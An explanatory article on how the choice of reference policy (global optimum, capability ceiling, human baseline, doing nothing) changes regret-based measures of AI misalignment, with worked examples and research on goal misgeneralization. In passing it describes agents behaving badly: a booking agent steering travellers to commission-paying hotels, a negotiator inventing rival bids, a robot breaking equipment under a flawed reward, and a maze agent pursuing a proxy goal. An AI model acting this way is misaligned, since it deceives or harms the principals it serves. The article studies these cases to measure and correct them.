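# Choosing the reference policy and baseline when measuring AI misalignment by regret

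## What regret measures and what it needs as input

In the evaluation of AI systems, regret is the value that a principal loses because an agent acted as it did and not as some other policy would have. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose utility counts, for example a traveller who has a software agent book her flights, or a company that uses one to negotiate with a supplier. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. The value of a policy in a given task is the expected utility to the principal when an agent follows that policy there. Regret is then a subtraction:

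$$\text{regret} = V(\text{reference}) - V(\text{agent})$$

V(agent) is the value of the agent's policy, and V(reference) is the value of the reference policy, which the evaluator chooses for comparison. Regret is positive when the principal would have done better with the reference policy and negative when the agent's policy did better.

The word "expected" matters. Suppose a booking agent chooses a ten-minute connection and the traveller happens to make it. The outcome was fine, but the value of the policy averages over the days on which she misses the flight, so luck on one trip does not lower the agent's regret. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, write the average out for an agent that acts step by step. A policy maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action, each state that follows earns a reward r, and a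 discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Their measure of an agent's performance also averages over the policies that the design process might have produced, so it evaluates that process. An evaluator assessing one finished agent holds the policy fixed.

A regret figure is incomplete without a named principal, because the formula does not specify one and there is often more than one candidate. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts the user, the designer, the company and people whom the system merely affects among the possible principals. He argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others. For example,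 a booking agent that steers travellers towards hotels that pay a commission might have low regret for the company that runs it and high regret for the traveller.

The utility must also be the principal's own, which may differ from the score that the developers trained the agent to maximize. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes training as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers then correct it for the next round. Ideally, he writes, the agent minimizes regret for the correctly specified reward function over the whole game. In his example, if a badly written reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and little is lost, but fixing the reward does not repair equipment that the robot has broken. A robot that breaks equipment could earn a high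 score on the reward it received and still have a large regret under the correct one.

### Where the idea comes from

The subtraction is older than AI. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, defines the "loss" of an act in a given state of the world. It is the income the person could have had if he had known that state for certain, minus the income of the act he chose. In symbols, with I(f; i) for the expected income of act f in state i:

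$$L(f; i) = \max_{f'} I(f'; i) - I(f; i)$$

Some writers had proposed to call this quantity regret. Savage avoided the word because he found it charged with emotion, and because it suggests that the person always finds out what he lost. Both cautions carry over to AI agents. Nobody has to feel anything for regret to be large, and the principal may never learn what a better policy would have brought her. (Savage claimed little originality for the idea, which he thought the statistician Abraham Wald had more than foreshadowed.)

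Savage used the example of a ladder to explain why he subtracted a reference. A person about to use a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Buying a new one brings an income of −1 unit of utility in either case. Using the old one brings +1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The loss from buying is 0 if the old ladder is defective, since buying is then the best act, and 2 if it is sound, since using it would have brought +1. A rule that ignores the reference and only maximizes the worst possible income would have the person buy a new ladder no matter how strongly tests indicated that the old one was sound, which Savage thought absurd.

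The subtraction also removes any part of the payoff that the choice could not affect. In another of Savage's examples, the person pays a tax of 10 or receives a bonus of 20 depending on a fact about some coins, regardless of what he decides, so the amount does not affect his loss. Likewise, an agent is not penalized for negotiating in a bad market if the reference policy faces the same market.

Savage's person decides for himself. Economists found a similar gap when one person decides on behalf of another, which adds a second source of loss. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives him some authority to decide. If both look after their own utility, the agent will not always act in the principal's interest. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can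 spend money on "bonding", which means guaranteeing that he will not take certain harmful actions or will pay compensation if he does. Some divergence usually remains between the agent's decisions and those that would maximize the principal's welfare. The "residual loss" is the dollar equivalent of the welfare she loses through this divergence. Agency costs are the sum of the monitoring spending, the bonding spending and the residual loss.

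A footnote in Jensen and Meckling's "Theory of the Firm" specifies that the residual loss depends on the decisions the agent makes given optimal monitoring and bonding, so it is the loss from a supervised agent. The same AI agent may have a small regret when a person approves every payment and a large one when nobody does. An evaluator therefore has to describe the oversight as part of the task and decide whether its cost counts in the principal's utility. If that cost is left out, expensive supervision can give an agent low regret.

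The regret an evaluator measures for an AI agent can include both Savage's loss from ignorance and Jensen and Meckling's loss from diverging interests. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, illustrate this with self-driving cars. One car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic road along the beach, which is a failure of alignment. Another takes an undesirable route because it cannot calculate the best one, which is a failure of capability. Sourbut and colleagues define the principals' "welfare regret" as the highest welfare they could have reached together minus the welfare they got. They then bound it by a sum with separate terms for misalignment and for lack of capability. They need a separate measure of each because regret is a single number that either failure can produce. The choice of reference matters largely because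 some references count the agent's lack of ability as regret and others exclude it.

### The candidates for the reference

Most notions of regret, as Marklund and colleagues note, take the best possible value as the reference. The formula works with any policy that has a value, though, and four candidates matter for measuring misalignment:

- The global optimum is the policy with the highest value to the principal among all policies that the task allows, and regret against it covers everything she missed, whatever the cause.
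- The capability ceiling is the highest value the agent could reach in the task if it used all its abilities for the principal, and regret against it covers only what the agent could have delivered and did not.
- The human baseline is the value that a specified human or group of humans reaches under specified conditions, and regret against it is what the principal loses by using the agent in their place.
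- The do-nothing baseline is the value that results if the agent takes no action, under a stated definition of no action, and positive regret against it means that the agent did harm.

The subtraction uses only the reference's value, so an evaluator who knows that a human negotiator reaches 70 does not need to know how the negotiator does it.

The floor, which is chosen separately, is the low end of the scale used to normalize regret. It is usually the value of random play or of the worst policy. An evaluator doesn't need a floor to calculate regret, only to express it as a share of that scale.

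Fields differ in the reference they use for regret, so numbers from different fields may not be comparable. The theory of online learning, which studies repeated decisions, usually compares a decision-maker's results with those of the best single choice in hindsight. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) does the same for several principals who each set incentives round after round. Each principal's regret is the gap between the utility it obtained and the utility it would have obtained from the best fixed incentive, given the incentives the others actually chose. "No regret" then means that the average gap per round shrinks to zero over time, though a principal might have done better still by varying its incentive from round to round. This regret also measures the principal's own choices rather than choices an AI agent makes for it.

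A more common mistake is to confuse the reference policy in a regret calculation with the "reference model" used in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs drift away from the copy's. Papers call the copy the reference model or, confusingly, the reference policy. It anchors training, and need not be any good for the principal. In a regret calculation, an evaluator compares the agent with the reference policy, but nothing pulls the agent towards it. The evaluator can choose the frozen copy as the reference policy to measure how much the last stage of training helped or harmed the principal, but has to state that choice.

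### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. One principal has two tasks, negotiating a contract and booking travel, and three agents, A, B and C, have each done both. All figures are values, meaning expected utilities to the principal. The example treats them as known exactly, though in practice they never are. The figure in brackets after an agent's value is the agent's capability ceiling in that task.

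| | Task 1: negotiating a contract | Task 2: booking travel |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 70 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 40 | 5 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 |
| Worst policy | −100 | −90 |
| Agent A | 60 (90) | 9 (10) |
| Agent B | 50 (52) | 4 (4) |
| Agent C | 75 (80) | 2 (8) |

The worst policy in the travel task is so bad because it leaks the principal's payment details. Most of what can go wrong in that task has little to do with flights.

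Agent A's negotiation, for example, has a value of 60. Its regret is 40 against the best possible policy, 30 against its own capability ceiling, 10 against the human, and −20 against doing nothing. All four figures are correct, and they describe the same behaviour in the same task. The principal did worse than she would have with the human negotiator but better than with no negotiation, and A could have got her much more.

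### Why a regret of 40 needs a scale

Whether 40 is a lot depends on the scale of the utility function, which is arbitrary. A utility function represents a principal's preferences over prospects, including gambles, and many functions represent the same preferences. Sourbut and colleagues state the standard result that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. This change is called a positive affine transformation. Utility therefore has no natural unit or zero, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

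Suppose the evaluator multiplies every utility in the negotiation by 3 and adds 50. The best possible policy is now worth 350, the human 260 and agent A 230. The principal's preferences have not changed in any respect, but A's regret against the best policy has gone from 40 to 120. The general case takes one line. If each value V becomes aV + b, with a greater than 0, then

$$(aV(\text{reference}) + b) - (aV(\text{agent}) + b) = a\,(V(\text{reference}) - V(\text{agent}))$$

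The constant b cancels and the multiplier a stays. Regret is therefore free of the arbitrary zero but keeps the arbitrary unit.

Changing the unit does not change the sign of a regret, the order of several agents' regrets within one task, or the ratio between regrets. A's regret against the best policy is four times its regret against the human on both scales (40 to 10 and 120 to 30). Ratios of values do change, since A reaches 60% of the best value on the first scale and about 66% on the second, so "the agent achieved 60% of the optimum" means nothing unless the zero point is specified. Dividing regret by the distance from the top of the scale to a floor in the same task also removes the multiplier.

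The unit of regret causes more trouble when the evaluator compares two tasks. Agent A's regret against the best possible policy is 40 in the negotiation and 1 in the travel task. These figures show where the principal loses more only if a point is worth the same to her in both tasks, and scoring the tasks separately does not ensure that. If the evaluator had scored travel in tenths of a point, the 1 would have been a 10. Jensen and Meckling avoid the problem by measuring the residual loss in dollars, which works as a common unit if somebody is willing to put a price on everything, including leaked payment details. A single utility function over both tasks would also work, if the evaluator can elicit one by asking the principal what she would trade in one task for a gain in the other.

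## When the choice of reference changes a ranking and when it cannot

Before choosing a reference, an evaluator has to decide what the regret figure is for. It might be used to rank several agents, to pass or fail one agent, or to measure how much the principal lost. If every agent does the same task and the evaluator compares them all with the same policy, the choice of that policy doesn't affect the ranking. It can still determine whether an agent passes, and it changes the size of the loss.

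### Why one shared reference cancels out

Write R for the value of the reference policy and V₁ and V₂ for the values of two agents in the same task. The difference between their regrets is

$$(R - V_1) - (R - V_2) = V_2 - V_1$$

R has disappeared, so the agent with the higher value has the lower regret whatever R is. The negotiation task from the invented example gives these regrets:

| Reference | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
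|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy (100) | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Human (70) | 10 | 20 | −5 |
| Doing nothing (40) | −20 | −10 | −35 |

The order is C, A, B in every row. Going down one row subtracts 30 from all three agents alike.

Changing the reference can change the sign of an agent's regret, and a verdict may depend on that sign. An evaluator who passes any agent with a regret of zero or less would fail all three agents against the best possible policy, pass only C against the human, and pass all three against doing nothing. Changing the tolerance can offset a change of reference, because requiring a regret of at most c is the same as requiring a value of at least R − c. In the negotiation, "no worse than the human" and "at most 30 below the best possible policy" both require a value of at least 70. Within one task, then, the reference affects a pass-or-fail test only by changing the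 value an agent needs to pass.

The reference affects the size of regret, and so the percentage by which it falls, even when the ranking stays the same. Replacing A with C lowers regret by 15 points in every row, because the difference in points doesn't depend on the reference. But that is a reduction of 37.5% against the best possible policy and 150% against the human. A developer who claims to have cut regret by some percentage therefore has to name the reference.

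The cancellation also survives adding up tasks, as long as the evaluator uses the same weights for every agent. With weight w for each task t,

$$\sum_t w_t (R_t - V_{i,t}) = \sum_t w_t R_t - \sum_t w_t V_{i,t}$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every agent i, even if the evaluator compares the agents with a human in one task and with doing nothing in another. If a point is worth the same to the principal in both tasks of the example, the agents' total values are 77 for C, 69 for A and 54 for B, and no choice of references changes that order. The weights can also be probabilities of different situations. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022), a paper about planning infrastructure such as power networks, uses this to show that minimizing expected regret is equivalent to minimizing expected cost.

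An evaluator can therefore rank agents without knowing R. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies methods that have a language model write several answers to a prompt and then select one with an imperfect scoring model. It defines a method's regret as the expected true reward of the optimal policy for that prompt minus the expected true reward of the method. The true reward is unknown in practice, so nobody can calculate the first term, but it is the same for all methods. The paper derives an upper bound on regret and compares bold selection rules with cautious ones using only the parts of the bound that depend on the rule. Dropping a part that both rules share does not change which bound is smaller, although a smaller bound does not prove a smaller regret.

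Even large errors in estimated values don't change a ranking if they are the same for every option. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested this kind of comparison on agents that use software tools. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the state of the environment, tried each permitted type of action, such as asking the user or making an irreversible change, and let the agent finish from there. They scored each outcome by success, minus penalties for the cost of interaction and for unauthorized irreversible actions. A separate model, the controller, then learned to predict these scores and pick the action with the highest predicted score.

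Liu and colleagues prove that if a controller misjudges the gap between the best action and any other by at most ε, the action it picks has a regret of at most ε. This holds even if the controller overestimates every action's utility by 100. Training the controller on the gaps as well as the outcomes raised the average utility of its choices by 0.0309 compared with training on outcomes alone, though the gain was less conclusive when they resampled whole families of related tasks.

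### Four ways the order can change

R cancels because all agents share it and the evaluator adds up regrets with fixed weights. If either condition fails, the ranking can depend on the reference.

An evaluator may give each agent its own reference, as happens with the capability ceiling. Agent 1 then has the lower regret exactly when

$$V_1 - V_2 > R_1 - R_2$$

so it has to lead in value by more than it leads in reference. In the negotiation, B's regret against its own ceiling is 2, C's is 5 and A's is 30, which moves B from last place to first. The same thing can happen by accident, for example if the evaluator tests each agent alongside a different human negotiator and subtracts that person's result.

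Normalizing can also change the order when there are several tasks. If F is the floor, the evaluator divides each regret by the range R − F in that task. Summed over tasks, agent 1 has the lower normalized regret when

$$\sum_t \frac{V_{1,t} - V_{2,t}}{R_t - F_t} > 0$$

After normalizing, the reference no longer cancels, because it helps set each task's weight. C beats A by 15 points in the negotiation and A beats C by 7 in the travel task, so C has the lower total regret before normalizing. After normalizing, A ranks ahead of C if the range in the negotiation is more than 15/7, or about 2.1, times the range in the travel task. With random play as the floor and the best possible policy as the top, the range is 100 in the negotiation and 10 in the travel task, so A comes first. A new reference can change the order here only if it changes the ratio between the ranges.

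A further case arises when the evaluator counts losses but ignores gains, so that the regret in each task becomes

$$\max(0,\; R_t - V_{i,t})$$

Capping an agent's credit at the reference value has the same effect as setting negative regret to zero, since R − min(V, R) equals max(0, R − V). Within one task, this can create ties but never ranks an agent above another with a higher value. Over both tasks of the example, the losses against the human add up to 4 for C, 10 for A and 22 for B. Against doing nothing, they add up to 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. C falls from first to last because A and B no longer lose anything in the negotiation, while C is still below the reference in the travel task.

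The order can also change if the evaluator judges each agent by its worst regret across situations whose probabilities nobody knows, such as an honest supplier and a dishonest one. The score of agent i is then

$$\max_s\,(R_s - V_{i,s})$$

where s runs over the situations. Raising R by the same amount in every situation raises every agent's score by that amount and leaves the order alone. Raising it in only one situation can change where an agent does worst, and this may happen to some agents and not to others.

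The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) sets out the rule for economists in its usual form, where the reference in each situation is the best option available there. Manski notes that the rule generally differs from maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The two coincide if the best available value is the same in all situations, because R is then a constant again.

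### How an option that nobody takes can change the winner

Suppose an investor is choosing between stocks, bonds and the money market without knowing what interest rates will do. The table gives the return on each and its worst regret before and after a fourth option, the gamble, becomes available.

| | Rates rise | Rates stay the same | Rates fall | Worst regret, three options | Worst regret, four options |
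|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | −4 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Bonds | −2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Money market | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Gamble | −5 | 12 | −5 | | 17 |

When bonds, stocks and the money market are all available, the best returns in the three scenarios are 3, 4 and 12. Bonds fall short of these by 5, 1 and 4, stocks by 7, 0 and 0, and the money market by 0, 2 and 11. Bonds rank first because their worst regret is 5, compared with 7 for stocks and 11 for the money market.

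The gamble pays 12 if rates stay the same, where the best return used to be 4. Every regret in that column therefore rises by 8, from 0 to 8 for stocks, from 1 to 9 for bonds, and from 2 to 10 for the money market. The other two columns don't change. Stocks now have the smallest worst regret, although the returns of stocks and bonds haven't changed.

The gamble itself comes last, with a worst regret of 17. It also has the lowest average return over the three situations, about 0.7 compared with 4 for stocks, 3 for bonds and 2 for the money market. An investor who was fairly sure rates would stay the same might take it, but one with no idea about rates would have little reason to.

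Averaging the regrets prevents the switch. If the three situations are equally likely, the gamble raises the average regret of each existing option by 8/3. Stocks go from 2⅓ to 5, bonds from 3⅓ to 6, and the money market from 4⅓ to 7, so their order does not change.

This problem arises when an evaluator uses the best result of any tested agent as the reference in each situation. If the rows of the table were agents and the columns were types of customer, adding a fourth agent that nobody would deploy could reverse the order of the top two. A reference chosen in advance, such as the results of a specified human, avoids this. So does the global optimum, because it is already defined over every policy the task allows. The optimum can still change if the evaluator changes what the task allows, for example by giving agents a new tool. That may raise the best possible value in only one situation,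 as the gamble did.

The rule is also open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is uniquely best in at least one situation, it can be made the winner by adding another option. The money market had by far the largest worst regret of the original three, but it is the best choice if rates rise. If we replace the gamble with an option that pays 10 if rates rise and −4 otherwise, the worst regrets become 14 for stocks, 12 for bonds, 11 for the money market and 16 for the new option, so the money market wins.

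Anderson and Zachary are concerned about firms that compete for public infrastructure projects. A developer who can submit several agents to the same benchmark would have a similar opportunity if the benchmark took its reference from the submissions and ranked agents by worst regret. Anderson and Zachary's result does not carry over when the reference in each situation is the median of the options' results, because one extreme entry has little influence on a median.

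A more sophisticated way of combining regrets does not remove the problem. Anderson and Zachary consider any continuous rule that chooses among at least three options and never rewards higher regret. They show that if changing a third option never reverses the order of two others, the rule must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

Changing a third option can raise the reference in one situation, which adds the same amount to the regrets of the other two options there. If such a shift must never reverse their order, the ranking can depend only on the differences between their regrets, and each situation's difference must have a fixed weight. The ranking must therefore use a weighted average of regret across situations. So an evaluator who wants to keep other options from affecting how two options rank has to use fixed weights or a reference that doesn't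 depend on the options being compared.

Many additions leave the order of the existing policies unchanged, even under minimax regret. If, in every situation, some existing policy is at least as good as the new one, every R stays the same and so does the order. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a formal version of this condition, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, among the axioms that characterize its form of minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition rules out the "decoy effect", in which adding an inferior version of a product makes the original look more attractive. The condition doesn't cover the gamble, which is strictly the best option when rates stay the same. An evaluator adding a policy to the reference set therefore only needs to check whether it raises the reference in any situation.

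### Is it irrational to depend on unused options?

In a 1954 paper that Manski quotes, the statistician Herman Chernoff describes a case in which the rule selects the third of four strategies, but selects the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. Chernoff considered this a very serious objection to the rule, because an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compares the behaviour to that of a customer who tells a butcher that, because the butcher has geese, she will take a duck rather than a chicken or a ham.

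One reply is that the other options affect how much was lost. If rates stay the same, an investor in bonds gets 3 whether or not the gamble is available. She could have had 12 with the gamble available, but only 4 without it. So she missed more when the gamble was available, and regret is supposed to measure missed opportunities.

Manski gives a different defence, arguing that violating the principle matters only if it lowers welfare. A unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other available option is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that one can't judge a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context.

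Savage also agrees with Chernoff that it would be absurd to say the rule selects the best act, but he knows of nobody who says so. People use it as a rule of thumb when they cannot work out what is best, for instance because their probabilities are too vague. He also finds the behaviour natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. This matters for AI agents whose principal is a company or a committee, since its members may disagree about which situation is likely.

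These replies are more convincing for some uses of the number than for others. If an evaluator wants to know how large the principal's worst missed opportunity might be, the figure should rise when a better policy becomes available. A ranking is harder to defend, because a reader who learns that agent A is better than agent B will assume that this is a fact about A and B, and won't expect it to change when somebody adds agent D to the comparison. Showing that the winner is undominated doesn't help much, since both A and B may be undominated.

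The reply about missed opportunities also depends on which options were available. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) discusses reasons to leave out plans that the decision-maker cannot achieve and opportunities already forgone. Suppose a negotiating agent turns down a good offer and the supplier withdraws it. An evaluator who judges only the agent's next decision can leave the offer out of the reference, because no policy can now obtain it. An evaluator who judges the whole negotiation has to include the offer, because otherwise the loss from refusing it will not count as regret.

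An evaluator can avoid choosing a reference by ranking agents on their worst value. In the investment example, the money market then ranks first, with a worst return of 1, whether or not the gamble is available. But a single situation in which every agent does badly can decide the ranking, even if the agents hardly differ there.

Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with choosing the option with the lowest worst cost, using a small simulation with two equally likely situations, three options and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.3286, against 0.3429 for the other rule, a modest advantage in an artificial setting. They also warn that worst-case rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few situations. An evaluator who reports worst regret should therefore list both the situations tested and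 the policies in the reference set, because adding to either can change the ranking.

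## Comparing the agent with the principal's best possible policy

Regret against the principal's best possible policy covers everything she missed, whether the agent had the wrong goal, misread the situation or lacked skill. If Π is the set of policies that the task allows, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - V(\text{agent})$$

This regret is never negative as long as Π includes the agent's own policy. A regret of zero means that no allowed policy would have served the principal better, so any misalignment the agent has did not leave her worse off in that task.

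In the invented example, the best possible policy is worth 100 in the negotiation and 10 in the travel task, which gives these regrets:

| | Negotiation | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Agent A | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Agent B | 50 | 6 | 56 |

If a point is again worth the same in both tasks, total regret ranks the agents in the same order as total value. It also shows how much room for improvement is left, which comparing the agents with each other would not. C beats A by 8 points, but a principal who uses C still misses 33 of the 110 points available. The regret in each task is also the most the principal could gain from improving the agent at that task. A loses 40 of its 41 points in the negotiation, so making A perfect at the travel task would gain the principal only 1 point.

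The 110 depends on three decisions by the evaluator: which actions the best policy may take, what information it may use, and whether its results in different tasks, or for different people, must be achievable together.

### Which actions the best policy may take

Suppose the best policy in the negotiation is worth 100 when we consider only policies that deal with a single supplier. If we also allowed policies that ask for rival bids, the best might be worth 130, and every agent's regret would rise by 30 although none of them had behaved differently. If we also allowed policies that invent rival bids, the best might be worth 150. An honest agent would then have a regret of at least 20, because no honest policy is worth more than 130.

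An evaluator who doesn't want to penalize honesty can remove policies that lie from Π or make sure that the principal's utility includes the harm lying does. With the second option, the best policy will still lie whenever the gain outweighs the harm.

The task description should also include limits on time and computing power. Without them, the best possible policy may be one that no existing computer could run, such as one that considers every possible sequence of offers before making the first. That policy may be the right reference for measuring how much value is possible in principle. An evaluator who wants to know what a better product could deliver this year would consider only policies that run on available hardware within the deadline.

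### What the best policy may know

Suppose an agent calls the toss of a fair coin on the principal's behalf. A correct call is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Any call has a 50% chance of being correct, so the best informed policy, meaning the best one that uses only information the agent could have when it acts, has a value of 5. A policy that always made the right call, which is known only after the toss, would have a value of 10.

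Against this hindsight optimum, a perfectly aligned agent has a regret of 5. An agent that is trying to ruin the principal also has a regret of 5, since it can't predict the coin either. The 5 is the value of knowing the result in advance, so we can't learn anything about the agent from it.

The best informed policy may still know more than the agent did, because it can use information the agent could have gathered but didn't. If the agent could have paid 1 to see the result before calling, the best informed policy pays and is worth 9, so an agent that guesses has a regret of 4. If the comparison left out such information, an agent could lower its regret by not reading things, such as the cancellation terms of a flight.

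Some reference policies use more information than the agent could have had, but not complete information. For example, if the coin lands on one side 80% of the time, either side is equally likely to be the favored one, and nobody can find out which it is, a reference policy might still be given the favored side but not the result of each flip. In the table, "feasible optimum" means the best informed policy.

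| Reference | What the policy knows when it calls | Value | Regret of an agent that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible optimum | Only what it could find out | 5 | 0 |
| Full-information optimum | Which side the coin favours | 8 | 3 |
| Hindsight optimum | How the coin lands | 10 | 5 |

Savage's "loss" uses the full-information optimum, since his person knows the state of the world for certain but may still face chance within it. Regret against that optimum has two parts:

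$$V(\text{full}) - V(\text{agent}) = [V(\text{full}) - V(\text{feasible})] + [V(\text{feasible}) - V(\text{agent})]$$

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for agents that can't see which situation they are in. They call the gap between the full-information optimum and the feasible optimum "irreducible regret", because no policy available to the agent can remove it. Using the full-information optimum as the reference adds the same amount to every agent's measured regret in the task. Evaluators measuring misalignment should therefore use the feasible optimum. References that assume more information than the agent has are useful for deciding how much to spend on information, for example on market data before a negotiation.

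### The best fixed action in hindsight

Online learning uses a more limited kind of hindsight. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the statistician James Hannan extended Savage's definition in 1957 from a single decision to a sequence of games. In the coin bet, the best fixed action is to call heads every time or tails every time, whichever would have earned more.

With a fair coin, an agent expects to earn 500 from 100 tosses. The more frequent side comes up about 54 times on average, so the best fixed call earns about 540. The table compares this with the other references.

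| Reference | Expected regret over 100 tosses | Over 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed policy | 0 | 0 |
| Best fixed call in hindsight | about 40 | about 400 |
| Correct call every time | 500 | 50,000 |

Regret per toss falls from 0.4 to 0.04 when measured against the best fixed call, but stays at 5 when measured against the correct call every time. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) calls regret against the best decision in each round "dynamic regret" and notes that it is never smaller than regret against the best fixed decision.

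*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a paper on when a system should hand a question to an expert, explains why researchers restrict the comparator. If it may change freely from round to round, the worst-case regret of any online algorithm grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret can't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. With a fixed comparator, good algorithms can make the average regret vanish. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives a standard guarantee for an algorithm that chooses among n actions over T rounds: its expected regret per round is at most of the order of

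$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{T}}$$

even if an adversary sets the rewards.

Luck still affects the comparison, because chance determines which fixed action turns out best. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) therefore distinguishes this "expected regret" from "pseudo-regret", which compares the learner's expected loss with that of a comparator chosen independently of the random outcomes. In the 100 coin bets, expected regret is about 40 and pseudo-regret is 0.

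The best fixed action can earn far less than the principal's best policy. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, always calling heads earns 500 over 100 tosses, and so does always calling tails. An agent that always calls heads therefore has no regret by this standard, although an agent that noticed the pattern could have earned about 1,000.

### Whether everyone can have their best outcome at once

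When several people or tasks are involved, the sum of the best results for each may be higher than any policy can achieve. Sourbut and colleagues show this with their two self-driving cars, which each choose between the autobahn and the beach road. Each car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road, minus a congestion penalty if both take the same road (3 on the autobahn, 2 at the beach). The first number in each cell is car 1's payoff.

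| | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beach |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1: beach | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff. The "maximal welfare" is 4, which the cars reach by taking different roads. The "ideal welfare" is 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself. An evaluator who used 6 as the reference would find a regret of at least 2 whatever the cars did.

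These payoffs represent the cars' own objectives, which may differ from what their passengers want. The principals' welfare regret uses the passengers' payoffs instead, with maximal welfare as the reference. Sourbut and colleagues treat the gap between maximal and ideal welfare as a separate quantity. This gap reflects conflict among the principals and is zero if they all have the same preferences.

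Even regret against the maximal welfare may not be the fault of any one agent. Each car in the table does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so two self-interested cars both take it and average 3, one point below the maximum. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare, even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time would miss these losses.

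The average also depends on how the evaluator scales each person's utility. Multiplying car 1's payoffs by 10 doesn't change its preferences, but the best outcome is now for car 1 to get the autobahn, when before it didn't matter which car got it.

A single principal with two tasks can face the same problem. In the invented example, she can get 110 points only if the best contract and the best trip are possible together. If the best contract required a meeting on the day of the best flight, the most she could get from both might be 104. Each total regret would then fall by 6, to 27 for C, 35 for A and 50 for B.

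### Using regret to find misaligned goals

Regret against the optimum can also help find situations where an agent's wrong goal matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well in those mazes as one that has learned to go to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates well, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

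This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. In training, pursuing the proxy goal required much the same behaviour as pursuing the true goal.

If the cheese is in the corner, the best route for the proxy goal is also the best route for the true goal, and regret is zero. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, a mouse that waits in the corner earns 0 while the best policy earns nearly 1. The experiments discount rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so with the cheese 20 steps away, the best policy earns 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, and the regret is the same. But if only 1% of the training mazes have reachable cheese outside the corner, the average regret is below 0.01, and training for a high average score does little to correct the mouse.

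Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two training objectives. They scale all values to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy within ε of the best score on its objective. They prove that a policy trained to maximize average value may pursue the proxy goal everywhere if at most a share ε of the training situations separate the two goals, whereas a policy trained to minimize the largest expected regret must be within ε of optimal in any mix of the situations.

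A policy that can observe which maze it is in could be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mix of mazes. This guarantee covers only situations that training can generate, and it assumes that the reward is correct even in the rare ones.

In practice, a second program, called the adversary, stores mazes where it estimates that the current policy's regret is high, and the mouse trains on those. The adversary needs an estimate of the best possible score in each maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the highest score the mouse had reached in that maze during training, and also tried the true optimum, which they calculated from the map.

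They used three environments:

- Cheese in the Corner is the maze described above.
- Cheese on a Dish has the dish as the proxy goal, and the cheese is usually on it in training.
- Keys and Chests rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key costs little. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

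In Keys and Chests, finding the true optimum meant checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and chests.

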